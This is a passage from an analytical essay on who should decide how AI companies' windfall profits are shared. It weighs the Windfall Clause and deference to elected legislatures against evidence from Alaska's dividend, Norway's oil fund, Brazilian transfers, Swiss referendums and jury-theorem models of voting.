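Experts could also adopt a method for acting under moral uncertainty, such as "maximise expected choiceworthiness". Someone 60 per cent confident in one moral theory and 40 per cent in another would score each option under both, multiply the scores by 0.6 and 0.4, and pick the option with the highest total. Steingrüber and Baum favour a mixture of expert and public judgement, with safeguards against any one company's AI becoming unavoidable.

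The starting point of their analysis applies almost unchanged to benefits, because people disagree about fair shares at least as much as about how a chatbot should behave. The argument that people know their own interests applies only in part. A farmer in Malawi knows better than any expert what she would do with $1,000. That is a good reason to send her cash instead of, say, free software, but it is no reason to think that voters in Ohio know what she needs.

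Giving money away is less clearly coercive, because leaving someone out of a payment doesn't stop her from doing anything she could do before. But attaching conditions to the payments could be coercive if people live on them, since refusing the conditions would mean losing their income. Switching to a competitor also doesn't help people who are left out. A user who dislikes one assistant can try another, but subscribing to another developer's assistant doesn't entitle her to a share of that developer's windfall.

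On the other hand, money is easier to compromise over than rules. A shopping assistant either buys the meat or doesn't, whereas a fund can distribute half its money by need and half in equal shares. A democratic decision about benefits is therefore less likely to settle too little to be useful. Overall, Steingrüber and Baum's analysis gives fairly weak support for democratic control of a single gift and much stronger support for democratic control of an income that people depend on.

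### Whether developers choose better

A developer could also justify keeping the decision by showing that its own choices get better results. O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Windfall Clause* that the best philanthropy often does more good per dollar than national governments do, partly because governments favour their own citizens. They cite analyses by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, which rated malaria prevention and deworming as more cost-effective than cash grants to the very poor, which already do a great deal of good. If the realistic alternatives are malaria prevention chosen by experts and $1,000 cheques to Americans chosen by voters, deferring would lead to more deaths.

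This is a serious objection, but it shows only that some givers do better than governments. The developers' record doesn't show that they are among those givers. OpenAI's fund for American charities, which the public didn't vote on, favors compatriots about as much as a national vote probably would.

A developer that wanted to rely on its results could publish its goals before giving, pay outsiders to measure what the money achieved, and compare this with what public programmes achieve for the same sum. If it clearly did better, the second premise would let it keep the decision. None of the giving described so far has come with such a comparison. Legislatures can hire the same experts as companies can. They may well ignore the advice, especially about helping foreigners, but that is an objection to voters' priorities, and voters are entitled to disagree with experts about those.

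Companies sometimes claim superior technical know-how and speed. An essay from Publix, a Berlin centre for journalism, criticises the idea that these entitle big technology firms to decide alone when and how to deploy AI. Even if they do, they don't entitle the firms to decide who should benefit, because knowing how to train a model doesn't help in choosing between a translator who has lost her job and a child at risk of malaria.

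The developers' interest in the outcome is easier to establish. O'Keefe and colleagues say that promising to share a windfall would help a company's reputation, attract staff and make governments less likely to tax or seize its assets. They cite one study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38 per cent lower wages than firms with a poor one. There is nothing wrong with a gift that also benefits the giver, but a company giving for these reasons will tend to favour recipients whose gratitude is useful to it. It has more reason to help a laid-off programmer in California, who can vote for a politician who wants to regulate AI, than a farmer in Malawi, who can't.

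In 1946, Union Minière, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, had made huge profits on uranium for the atomic bomb and feared criticism and nationalisation. O'Keefe and colleagues recount that it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor turned it down because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits. The people of the Congo had not elected him, so giving the money to his government would not have been deference to democracy.

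### Whether the democratic route works

Himmelreich's four other objections all bear on this premise. He argues that wider participation duplicates existing institutions, uses resources in a way that leads to injustice, is morally short-sighted, and is the wrong response to the injustices that motivate it. He is criticizing participation in the design, use and governance of AI. Wielinga and Buijsman note that "democratizing AI" can also mean sharing its profits, which is not his main target.

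Developers have good reason not to duplicate an available legislature by setting up their own assemblies, but that doesn't justify keeping the decision for themselves. Himmelreich himself concludes that the public should improve the democratic quality of the agencies and officials who already carry out collective decisions, an approach that would suit a public fund well.

He is also right that the most marginalised people lack "the time, the money, the relevant social capital" to take part effectively. Wielinga and Buijsman suggest paying participants, which would help in a citizens' assembly of a few hundred people. When a whole country takes part, an ordinary election demands much less of each person than months of listening sessions.

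The charge of short-sightedness is harder to answer, because voters deciding on AI benefits could easily overlook people abroad and people not yet born. Corporate boards overlook them too, so this is a reason to set limits on the vote, but not obviously a reason to let boards decide instead.

A vote is the wrong remedy for a novelist whose books a company used without permission, because she is owed payment and voters might deny it to her. Courts should settle such debts first. Most of the money from AI would still be left, and courts could not decide how to divide it, because most possible recipients have needs rather than legal claims.

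In *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) describe eight common arguments against democratising AI as misconceptions, while accepting that democratisation may have drawbacks. In *What’s Democratic About ‘Democratizing AI’?*, Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg, Reich and colleagues criticise technology companies that talk about democracy without working out how people would govern anything together. A developer that hands out free accounts and calls this democratisation is open to that criticism, because the account holders still have no part in its decisions.

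A more practical problem is that governments can be slow. O'Keefe and colleagues quote a warning by Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn that governments facing rapid change may rush through bad rules or let good ones become outdated, and that international norms and institutions typically take years or decades to build. O'Keefe and colleagues add that taxing a windfall will be much harder once a company has trillions to spend on lobbying. Delay therefore favours developers, so they can't treat it as neutral.

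A developer that sets money aside for the legislature can reduce the harm by handing it to independent trustees, spending a fixed part at once on urgent needs, and naming in advance a recipient who gets the rest if the legislature hasn't acted by a set date. This would still involve some private judgement about what is urgent, but much less than an open-ended power to decide would.

Another worry is that deference would make the state too powerful. A government holding half the shares in every leading AI company would control both the police and the most capable machines, and it would depend less on its citizens' taxes and goodwill. But a legislature can decide who gets the money without letting the executive hold it. Congress could fix a formula, such as equal payments to every adult, and leave the assets with trustees. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest non-voting shares and several trusts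 in different countries, so that money could stop flowing to any trust that became corrupt. However, non-voting shares leave control of the machines with the company, where power may already be too concentrated.

The argument also applies only where a government holds elections it can lose. If those elections stop, people can no longer correct the government's mistakes by voting, and a developer no longer has this reason to defer. China's Company Law requires firms to "accept supervision by the government and the public", but a Chinese developer that followed the government's instructions would be obeying the state, not deferring to a democratic decision.

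Even in a healthy democracy, people can correct some mistakes more easily than others, so the case for deference is stronger for decisions about a yearly flow of money than for a single irreversible decision.

The biggest gap in the argument for deference concerns foreigners. A national election gives Americans a reason to accept the result, because they had a vote and will have another, but a farmer in Malawi has no vote and so no such reason. The argument therefore supports letting Congress decide what Americans receive. A developer that lets Congress exclude everybody else still needs some other justification, and there is no world legislature whose decision could provide one.

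### A promise made in advance

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom proposed a "common good principle" for the whole world, which holds that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. He thought companies could still profit under this principle. A company could keep all its profits up to some very high amount, such as a trillion dollars a year, and share the excess with everyone. The principle doesn't specify who should decide how the benefits are shared.

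O'Keefe and colleagues developed this into the Windfall Clause, a company's binding promise to donate part of its profits if they reach extraordinary levels. The amount depends on the company's annual pre-tax profit as a share of world output. As with a progressive income tax, each rate applies only to the profit within its band. Their example is a company that makes $5 trillion in 2060, when the OECD expects world output to be $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars.

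| Profit as a share of world output | Rate | Profit in this band | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |

The company would owe $488.12 billion, just under 10 per cent of its profit. That is more than twice what the main donor countries gave in official aid in 2024, but only about $49 for each of the roughly ten billion people likely to be alive in 2060.

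The clause does very little when profits are smaller. World output is now roughly $120 trillion, so a company would owe nothing on its first $120 billion of profit. One that made $200 billion would owe 1 per cent of the remaining $80 billion, which is $800 million. O’Keefe and colleagues designed the clause for the unlikely case of extreme profits and meant it to work alongside taxes. It would affect almost none of the decisions that developers face today.

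The bar was set so high for a legal reason. Company directors must act in the interests of the company, and courts in Delaware, where many large American firms are incorporated, judge a promise by what it could reasonably have been expected to cost when it was made. A firm in 2019 with a 1 per cent chance of owing $488 billion a year for ever from 2060 would face an expected cost of about $649 million if future payments are discounted by 10 per cent a year, which is large for a corporate donation but not absurd. The more usual discounting formula gives about $1.1 billion.

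The calculation is very sensitive to timing. If the same payments were only ten years away and had a 10 per cent chance of happening, the expected cost by the same method would be about $170 billion. Directors would find a cost that large much harder to defend to shareholders. O'Keefe and colleagues anticipated this and called the project time-sensitive, since a company that expects a windfall has less reason to promise to give it away.

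### Who would hand out the windfall

O'Keefe and colleagues want the body distributing the money to meet four aims, which they accept can conflict. It should be effective, which in its broadest sense means doing as much good as possible with each dollar. It should be accountable, so that nobody can divert the money to narrow or corrupt purposes, and legitimate, giving everyone some voice. Companies should also be willing to sign up, which might mean giving them some influence over the spending.

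Effectiveness and legitimacy conflict most clearly over how much money should go to poor countries. The most effective projects are mostly in the poorest places, and O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that people elsewhere might object to getting nothing. They suggest that every country could receive a set amount, which would make the plan more acceptable but put some money where it does less good. Giving companies influence over the spending is worse for legitimacy, because it hands part of the decision back to those whose interests made the clause necessary.

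Their three sketches of a distributor strike different balances. A Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would let experts choose the most cost-effective projects. An AI for Good Fund would finance uses of AI that serve the United Nations' development goals, under a board that might include governments, AI companies, development experts and elected representatives. A Windfall Trust would make everyone alive an equal beneficiary, with the right to sue the trustees. They describe the trust as distributing money democratically, but equal shares wouldn't give the beneficiaries an equal say in how the money is distributed, so they couldn't vote to give more to the poor.

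A company that signs a clause therefore binds itself but does not necessarily defer to anyone. It would defer if an elected body or a citizens' assembly chose the recipients. That arrangement could reach level 4 on the scale of Ovadya and colleagues, since the profits would trigger the process automatically.

O'Keefe and colleagues agree that taxes often have more legitimacy than private arrangements, and a company that signed the clause would still have to pay its taxes. They tentatively propose that a tax could replace the donation if an independent global body judged it suitable. They wouldn't want a badly designed national tax to replace a well-run global clause. This review would protect foreigners from a selfish legislature, but it would also let an unelected body judge an elected government's tax.

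### Loopholes and executives

Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, doubted in 2020 that any such promise would hold. A company that had signed the clause and then made $11 trillion in a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape that year's payment. The clause's drafters have to work beforehand, on a tiny fraction of that budget. Even if they had $10 million, the company could outspend them by a million to one.

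Leike admitted that he had made these numbers up, but he couldn't find any legal contest so uneven. In the American tobacco settlement, the companies had to pay $206 billion over 25 years, and the states' legal fees came to more than $8 billion. To match his ratio, the companies would have had to spend less than $8,000. The two campaigners who lost a libel case to McDonald's had about £30,000, and the company had several million pounds, less than 1,000 times as much.

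His figures overstate what the company would gain under the illustrative rates. With world output at $120 trillion, a profit of $11 trillion would create a debt of about $2 trillion, so the company would have no reason to spend more than that to avoid it. The ratio falls to 1 to 200,000, still far beyond any precedent. A better reply is that legal spending has diminishing returns, because after the first few hundred excellent lawyers the next thousand add little. The defenders would also have more than the drafting budget, since recipients owed $2 trillion could easily find investors to finance a lawsuit.

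O'Keefe and colleagues try to close the obvious loopholes. The clause would count subsidiaries' profits and the proceeds from any sale of the company's AI systems as profit, and the company could not lawfully pay out the money as dividends before meeting its debts. The company could also be required to pay the distributors' legal fees and give them any AI that would help the company in court. They admit that other loopholes probably remain, and that a company this rich might bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. A developer could avoid much of the problem by transferring shares now, while it has less to lose, but that would cost it more today, so it would be harder to persuade.

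Larks, a pseudonymous writer, was more worried about what would happen if companies kept the promise. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* (2023) argues that in practice the company's managers would control the donations. Take a chief executive who owns 10 per cent of a company. Without a clause, she can spend 10 per cent of the profits as she likes. If half the profits go to good causes, her share falls to 5 per cent, but she may also direct the 50 per cent that is donated. For someone with political ambitions that could be the better deal, and it would give her more reason to race her rivals to build the most powerful AI. The donated money would otherwise have gone to a wide range of shareholders, including pension funds.

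Commenters replied that a board could supervise the giving, or that shareholders could direct it in proportion to their holdings. Larks thought boards at many technology start-ups were too weak to restrain their founders, and said that shareholder control would make the clause less distinctive. The commenter who suggested shareholder control also pointed out that the original proposal sends the money to a trust outside the company's control, which answers the objection to the proposal as written. Larks responded that he was criticising what companies would probably do in practice, since they would have great discretion in setting up the trust. He preferred to name the beneficiaries in advance. He listed options including equal cash payments to everyone, the US government and the United Nations, but thought none of them ideal.

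Anthropic's planned Public Benefit Fund partly supports his worry. Unlike a Windfall Clause, the pledge doesn't depend on a windfall, and it has the advantage of being due much sooner. But the fund will be part of the company, and its beneficiaries were still undecided in October 2026.

No developer is publicly known to have adopted a Windfall Clause. In 2023, Larks knew of no company that had set up a legally binding trust for one. OpenAI once had a similar arrangement. It capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the first round, and anything above the cap would have gone to its nonprofit. OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025 and instead gave the nonprofit a stake of about a quarter of the company.

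OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft contained another advance commitment, which excluded AGI from the technology that Microsoft could use. That term has also ended, as Willison (2026) records in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. Neither change required a trillion-dollar legal battle, because the parties to a contract can change it whenever they all agree. As a partial safeguard, O’Keefe and colleagues suggest giving an outside party the right to sue if the managers of a windfall fund neglect its purpose. A developer that wanted its promise to last would have to give outsiders a similar right against the company itself, before it knew how much the promise would cost.

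## How elected governments have distributed earlier windfalls

The case for deference is stronger if elected governments handle sudden wealth reasonably well. Several have come into such wealth, usually from oil, and their records give some idea of whether ordinary people got the money and whether voters could correct mistakes.

### Alaska's dividend

Alaska's legislators quickly spent an early oil windfall of nearly $900 million, as Jones and Marinescu (2022) recount in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*. In 1976 Alaskans voted by 75,588 to 38,518 to amend the state constitution so that at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties and similar income would go into a Permanent Fund. The state may invest the principal but can't spend it without another popular vote. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *A Legacy of Stewardship for Generations* presents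 this safeguard as part of a wider effort to keep politicians away from the money. Cole, in *The Permanent Fund at 50*, points out that most of the money had not yet arrived, so people found it easier to agree to live without it. The Windfall Clause also relies on people being more willing to give up money they don't yet have.

Alaska's legislature created a yearly dividend in 1980. Its first version would have paid each adult $50 for every year of residence since statehood in 1959, so payments would have ranged from $50 for someone who had arrived a year earlier to $1,050 for the longest-standing residents. Two newcomers sued, and in 1982 the US Supreme Court struck the scheme down. Alaska then paid everyone the same $1,000, so the fund became famous for equal payments partly because a court had overruled elected politicians. Children receive the dividend too, as do refugees and other non-citizens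 who live there permanently.

For decades, a formula based on the Alaska Permanent Fund's recent returns set the size of its dividend. In 2016, with the state in deficit, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the $1.362 billion that the legislature had set aside for dividends, which cut each person's payment to $1,022. One serving and two former legislators sued the state. The Alaska Supreme Court upheld the veto in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017), because the state constitution protects the fund's principal but leaves its income to the ordinary budget process.

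Voters had already rejected this use of the money in a 1999 advisory vote, when about 83 per cent opposed spending the fund's earnings to help balance the budget. In 2018 they elected a governor, Mike Dunleavy, who promised to restore the full dividend. But legislators have since set the amount each year, usually well below what the old formula would have given. The 2025 payment of $1,000 was the smallest ever after adjusting for inflation, according to KTOO's *Hey Alaskans, it's time to file for your PFD* (2026).

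The dispute continued in 2026. A state House committee backed a dividend of about $3,800, which would have used nearly half of the state's $3 billion rainy-day fund. Senator Bert Stedman, who helps write the budget, preferred to repair schools he described as "literally falling apart". The final payment was $1,000 plus $200 for energy bills, according to El Cronista's *Alaska sends $1,200 payments in October* (2026). The $1,000 dividend costs about $600 million for nearly 600,000 people. The Permanent Fund had recently sent the state $3.8 billion in a year, about two-thirds of the revenue that legislators can spend freely, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026).

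Spending more on schools is reasonable, but cutting the dividend is a harsh way to pay for them. A $1,000 cut costs someone with an income of $20,000 a year 5 per cent of it, but someone with $200,000 only 0.5 per cent. Economists therefore compare dividend cuts to a regressive tax, as KTOO noted in *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices* (2026). Legislators could instead have revived the income tax, which Alaska abolished in 1980, and designed it to take more from the rich. An AI developer that gave money to a similar fund should expect politicians to redirect much of the income eventually, unless the constitution protected the payments as well as the principal.

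Another worry about paying everybody is that people will stop working. Almost every Alaskan gets the dividend, so Jones and Marinescu couldn't compare recipients with their neighbours. They compared the state with a "synthetic Alaska", a weighted average of states such as Utah, Wyoming and Washington that had resembled Alaska before 1982. Over the next three decades, the share of people in work was 0.1 percentage points higher in Alaska than in the synthetic version, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 3.0 points lower to 3.3 points higher. The share working part time was 1.8 points higher, an increase of 17 per cent.

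A study of Swedish lottery winners had implied that the dividend should reduce employment by 1.7 percentage points. Jones and Marinescu think that Alaskans spent their dividends locally and so created jobs that made up for the loss. That is plausible, but the confidence interval around their estimate is wide enough to include a 1.7-point fall. Their results make a collapse in employment very unlikely but don't rule out a modest decline. They are also weak evidence about payments big enough to live on, since the average family received about $3,900 a year.

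### Norway's savings

Norway claimed the oil under its seabed in 1963, six years before anyone found a large field there. It taxes oil companies' profits at 78 per cent, owns shares in many of the fields, and puts the proceeds into the Government Pension Fund Global, which parliament set up in 1990. The fund invests only abroad. At the end of 2025 it was worth roughly $2 trillion, or about $350,000 for each Norwegian.

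Money can leave Norway's fund only for the national budget, and only if parliament votes for it, so people receive it as public services, pensions and lower taxes rather than as cheques. Under a guideline from 2001, governments should on average spend no more than the fund's expected return after inflation. They first put that return at 4 per cent a year and lowered it to 3 per cent in 2017. They can spend more than this in a recession and should spend less in a boom. Three per cent of the fund's $2 trillion is $60 billion, or almost $11,000 per person.

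Norway's parliament could drop the spending guideline by a simple majority in the next budget. The guideline has much weaker legal protection than the principal of Alaska's fund, yet Norway's politicians have mostly kept to it. The Progress Party had campaigned for years to spend more of the oil money, but it held the finance ministry when the government lowered the spending limit.

Norway's decision to save its oil revenue is a strong example in favour of deference, but Norway was a stable democracy with a capable civil service long before it had oil. Britain took oil from the same sea and spent the revenue as it came in. Elected governments chose both policies, so a developer can't assume that a legislature will save a windfall just because Norway's did.

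### Larger transfers in Brazil

Countries differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell how sudden wealth affects their politics. Brazil provides a cleaner test, because a federal rule gives some towns more money than others for reasons unrelated to how well they are run.

The rule sorts municipalities into brackets by population. A town with slightly more than 10,189 people is entitled to about a third more money than a town in the same state with slightly fewer. The two towns should otherwise be much alike, so any consistent difference between their governments probably comes from the money. *The Political Resource Curse* (Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues, 2012) compared towns around seven of these population thresholds. Some towns received more or less than the rule prescribed, so the study used the amount each should have received to isolate the rule's effect.

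The study measured corruption using federal audits of 1,202 municipalities chosen by public lottery. It measured political results using a larger sample of 2,877 elections in which the mayor ran again.

| Outcome | Average | Effect of 10 per cent more in transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors found any irregularity | 79% | up 4.6 points |
| Auditors found a severe irregularity, such as fraud or rigged bidding | 46% | up 7.3 points |
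| Share of audited money involved in severe irregularities | 2.1% | up 0.9 points |
| Mayor's opponents who had a college degree | 44% | down 2.7 points |
| Mayor won re-election | 59% | up 4 points |

Brollo and colleagues explain this with a model in which voters can see public services but not theft. A mayor who steals 10 from a budget of 100 cuts services by a tenth, and voters may conclude that he is incompetent. If the budget is 200, the same theft cuts services by only a twentieth, so he is more likely to get away with it. The chance to steal more also attracts candidates who have less to lose from a scandal, and an incumbent who faces weaker opponents can steal more still. Consistent with the model, mayors whose corruption became public before an election were less likely to win another term, but severe corruption reduced their chances less where transfers were larger.

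Severe irregularities, however, involved only about 2 per cent of the money that auditors checked, and the broader measure includes some bad administration. Brollo and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Stephan Litschig, who found that larger transfers raised spending on schools and improved literacy. Francesco Caselli and Guy Michaels found, by contrast, that oil money increased Brazilian towns' spending on services but did little to improve those services.

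Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan found less corruption in Brazilian towns whose mayors could run for re-election than in towns whose mayors could not. Elections therefore seem to restrain theft, although a windfall weakens the restraint. A developer worried about corruption could favour equal payments under a fixed formula, which leave officials much less to steal than a construction budget does. It would have less reason to keep the money, since the Brazilian results on windfalls compare elected mayors who had more money with those who had less, and include no cases where a company decided how to use it.

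### Voters, taxes and the affluent

Even an honest government may give most of the money to people who don't need it, though economists have a simple reason to expect otherwise. In a model that Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard published in 1981, the government taxes everyone's income at the same rate and divides the proceeds equally, so people with below-average incomes gain from at least some tax. Taxes also waste money, because people work less or hide what they earn, and the waste grows as the rate rises.

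Suppose that a government taxes income at a rate of t and shares the revenue equally, and that the tax wastes t²/2 of average income. If average income is m, a voter with income y ends up with (1 − t)y + tm − (t²/2)m. This is highest when t = 1 − y/m. If average income is $80,000 and the middle voter earns $60,000, a majority will choose a tax of 25 per cent. If only richer people can vote and the middle voter among them earns $100,000, a majority will choose no tax. Giving poorer people the vote should therefore raise taxes and reduce inequality.

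There is better evidence for the prediction that democracies collect more tax than for the prediction that they reduce inequality. In *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality*, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2013) studied what changed when countries became democratic or stopped being so, using data from up to 184 countries between 1960 and 2010. In the long run, democracy was associated with tax revenue about 16 per cent higher as a share of national income, equivalent to a rise from 16 per cent of national income to about 18.5 per cent. The researchers found no reliable change in inequality, but the data in many countries are poor enough to hide a real fall. They don't claim to have shown cause and effect.

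They suggest several reasons why inequality might not fall. Rich people who lose formal power can buy it back through lobbying or control of political parties. This explanation is supported by evidence that inequality tended to rise after democratisation in countries where a few people owned most of the land. The middle class may also vote for benefits that go mainly to itself. Finally, democracy can open good jobs and business opportunities to people the old regime excluded, some of whom then become much richer than others.

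The best-known evidence of this kind for the United States is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They took 1,779 survey questions about proposed national policies from 1981 to 2002, estimated how people with middle incomes and people at the 90th percentile of income had answered, and checked whether the government adopted each policy within four years. A change happened about 18 per cent of the time when one in five affluent people favoured it, and about 45 per cent of the time when four in five did. After Gilens and Page allowed for the wishes of affluent people and organised interest groups, the opinions of middle-income people made almost no difference to whether a policy was adopted.

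Critics replied that the two income groups usually want the same things, which makes it hard to tell which group the government is listening to. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien re-examined Gilens and Page's 1,779 questions and found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185. The affluent got their way on 53 per cent of those and the middle on 47 per cent. Omar Bashir's 2015 simulations suggested that Gilens and Page's method badly underestimates the influence of middle-income people.

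These are good reasons to doubt that ordinary Americans have no influence. But Gilens and Page had already argued that people who get what they want only because richer people also want it don't have much power. This matters most when the two groups want different things, as they well might over whether to spend AI profits on equal payments or a cut in capital gains tax. The affluent group in Gilens and Page's study had household incomes of only about $146,000 in 2012 prices, so the study can't measure how often billionaires get their way.

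Even if the US government listens mainly to the richest tenth of Americans, it has to please over 30 million people, far more than a company's board does. Some people who run or finance AI companies also try to influence elections. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that opposes strict regulation of AI, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. A developer that helps capture a legislature can't reasonably use that capture as a reason not to defer to it.

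### Swiss referendums

Switzerland puts many questions about money directly to voters. In June 2016, about 77 per cent voted against a constitutional amendment to give everyone an unconditional basic income. The text left the amount to parliament, but campaigners suggested 2,500 francs a month for each adult and 625 for each child. The government estimated the gross cost at 208 billion francs a year and recommended a no vote. The result shows that voters can reject an expensive benefit, but because the plan would have required higher taxes or cuts elsewhere, it doesn't show what they would do with money that had already arrived.

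In 2002, Swiss voters considered two plans for 1,300 tonnes of gold that the central bank no longer needed. One would have given the gold to the state pension fund. The other would have invested the proceeds and divided the returns between pensions, the cantons (Switzerland's states) and a foundation for humanitarian work at home and abroad. Voters narrowly rejected both. The authorities eventually applied the usual rule for the central bank's profits, which gave two-thirds of about 21 billion francs to the cantons and one-third to the federal government. A developer that leaves a windfall to voters should therefore make sure beforehand that the voters can accept what happens if every proposal fails.

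Swiss voters are not always frugal. In 2024, 58 per cent approved a thirteenth monthly pension payment each year before anyone had settled how to pay for it. Both rich and poor pensioners gained, and people of working age could expect to bear much of the cost.

### How AI income differs from oil income

The international evidence mainly compares democracies with autocracies, and an autocracy is a poor proxy for an AI developer. Unlike a dictator, a developer cannot tax or imprison people, and its customers can leave. An AI system that recommended how to divide a fund would differ from both. The cases can show that elected governments sometimes share windfalls widely and sometimes waste them, but not whether a company or an AI system would have done better or worse with the same money.

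Another difference is that Alaska and Norway owned their oil before any company pumped it, so companies that wanted it had to accept the government's terms, whereas AI developers already own their models. Developers can also move their headquarters or book their profits in another country, while an oilfield cannot be moved. In the example above, if the threat of departure doubled the waste from taxation, the middle voter's preferred rate would fall from 25 to 12.5 per cent. Voluntary deference would remove this problem, because a developer that had promised to follow the legislature's decision would not be threatening to leave.

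The effect of size is harder to predict. The Sanders fund's payout of roughly $350 billion a year would equal about 5 per cent of federal spending, so the federal government would depend on it far less than Alaska's government depends on the Permanent Fund. If AI systems came to produce most of the country's income, the government might rely on a handful of companies for nearly all its revenue. The Brazilian results suggest that voters would then find it harder to hold politicians to account, but those results come from differences in the budgets of small towns, and nobody knows whether the effect would keep growing at that scale. Norwegians have a strong reason to save because oil runs out. Voters who expected AI profits to keep rising would have less reason to save for later generations, who might be much richer than they are.

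## What it would mean for a machine to decide better than a vote

If someone claims that an AI system would have divided Alaska's oil money better than the state's legislators did, they could mean three things. The system might have come closer to the correct answer to some question, such as which scheme reduces poverty most. It might have given Alaskans more of what they wanted. Or it might have been fairer. Paying the entire dividend to the poorest tenth of Alaskans would probably have reduced poverty more than equal payments did. But most Alaskans would have received nothing and might well have voted against it, and people could argue for years about which scheme was fairer.

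Ballot papers often blur these standards. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, discuss the 2016 British referendum on European Union membership. Asking voters what they "prefer" invites a preference, while asking what is "better for the UK" invites a judgement that could be mistaken. Voters were actually asked what the UK "should" do, which they could read either way. Nobody can say whether a machine would answer better than the voters without first settling which question the voters were answering.

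### Finding the correct answer

Suppose a legislature has agreed to spend a fund on reducing child poverty and must choose between cash for parents and free childcare. One will reduce poverty more, whatever anybody believes. Condorcet's jury theorem suggests that a vote is a good way to find out which, as long as voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. The original version, from 1785, also assumes that voters are equally accurate.

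If each voter is right 55 per cent of the time, the probability that three voters are all right is 0.55³, or about 0.166, and the probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.55² × 0.45, or about 0.408. Their majority is right about 57 per cent of the time, slightly more often than any one of them. A majority of 101 voters is right about 84 per cent of the time, and a majority of 1,001 more than 99.9 per cent. A machine that was right 95 per cent of the time would be right more often than the majority of 101 voters but less often than the majority of 1,001. A majority vote of about 270 people would match it, and many national parliaments have more members than that.

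The machine could also be one voter among many. If everyone judges independently and neither option starts out more likely to be correct, the most accurate rule gives more weight to more accurate voters, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. The standard weight is ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the voter's accuracy. The machine's weight is about 2.94 and each 55 per cent voter's is about 0.20, so the machine counts for slightly less than 15 people. If the people vote against the machine by a margin of 15, they should overrule it, even though it is far more reliable than any of them.

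Real voters aren't independent, even if they never speak to one another, because they read the same news and hear the same false claims. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer in a security video. Adding jurors doesn't help, because they all watch the same video. Americans overestimate spending on foreign aid, and that shared error could mislead a national electorate in the same way.

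Suppose a shared mistake lowers every voter's accuracy to 0.4 on one question in ten and leaves it at 0.55 on the rest. On the misleading question, a single voter is right 40 per cent of the time, a majority of 101 voters about 2 per cent of the time, and a majority of a huge electorate almost never. By the law of large numbers, the huge electorate gets the other nine questions right, so its overall accuracy is about 90 per cent. The machine, at 95 per cent, is now more reliable. If its mistakes are unrelated to the voters', it will be right and they wrong on 9.5 per cent of questions, and the reverse on 4.5 per cent. The machine will therefore be right in about two-thirds of their disagreements.

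Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that the theorem's two assumptions, that jurors err independently and that each is more likely to be right than wrong, are hardly ever plausible together. Jurors' errors may be independent if we look at each set of circumstances separately, because among jurors who have all seen the same video, one juror's error doesn't help predict another's. But if the video is misleading, each of those jurors is more likely to be wrong than right. Dietrich and Spiekermann still think larger groups tend to be more reliable, as long as circumstances help voters more often than they mislead them, but they reject the idea that huge groups are infallible.

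The figures of 95 per cent and one question in ten are invented. Shared mistakes could also affect a machine, because it learns largely from what people have written and may repeat their errors. A thousand copies of it would all give the same opinion.

A popular chatbot could also make voters less independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann discuss groups in which each member copies an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise judges independently. If independent judgements are right with probability p, a huge group remains almost certain to be right only if the probability of copying is below 1 − 1/(2p). For voters who are right 55 per cent of the time, that limit is about 9 per cent. If a tenth of a huge electorate copied the same chatbot and everyone else judged independently, the majority would be right only as often as the chatbot. Compared with near certainty, that would be a small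 loss if the chatbot were right 95 per cent of the time and a large one if it were right 70 per cent of the time.

All this requires a correct answer, and there may not be one to the question of whether to spend the money on poor children or on the novelists whose books trained the models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the theorem doesn't require timeless moral facts. A standard that a society adopted before the vote would be enough. That helps once a legislature has chosen its goal, but much of the dispute over AI benefits is about which goal to choose.

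### Whether mixed groups have an advantage

Voting adds up judgements people already have. People who work together may also find solutions that none would have found alone, and some defenders of democracy think large, diverse groups are especially good at this. They often cite the computer model in Hong and Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004).

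The model has 2,000 points in a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each "problem solver" is a short program with three step lengths of up to 12, such as 1, 4 and 11. It checks the points that many places ahead, moves whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when none of its steps leads to one. In a group, each program starts where the previous one stopped, and the search ends when none of them can find a higher value.

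Over 50 trials, groups of ten random programs reached an average value of 94.53, compared with 92.56 for groups of the ten best programs. Individually, the best programs did better in a typical run, averaging 87.1 against 85.6 for the random ones. Hong and Page explain that the best programs resemble one another and so get stuck in the same places.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore used this result in *Democratic Reason* (2013) to argue for including as many people as possible. Nobody knows beforehand which ways of thinking a political problem will require, and a small group of clever people is likely to lack some of them. A discussion among all citizens, or among a large group chosen by lottery if there are too many citizens for one discussion, is more likely to include them. A majority vote can then settle what the discussion leaves open.

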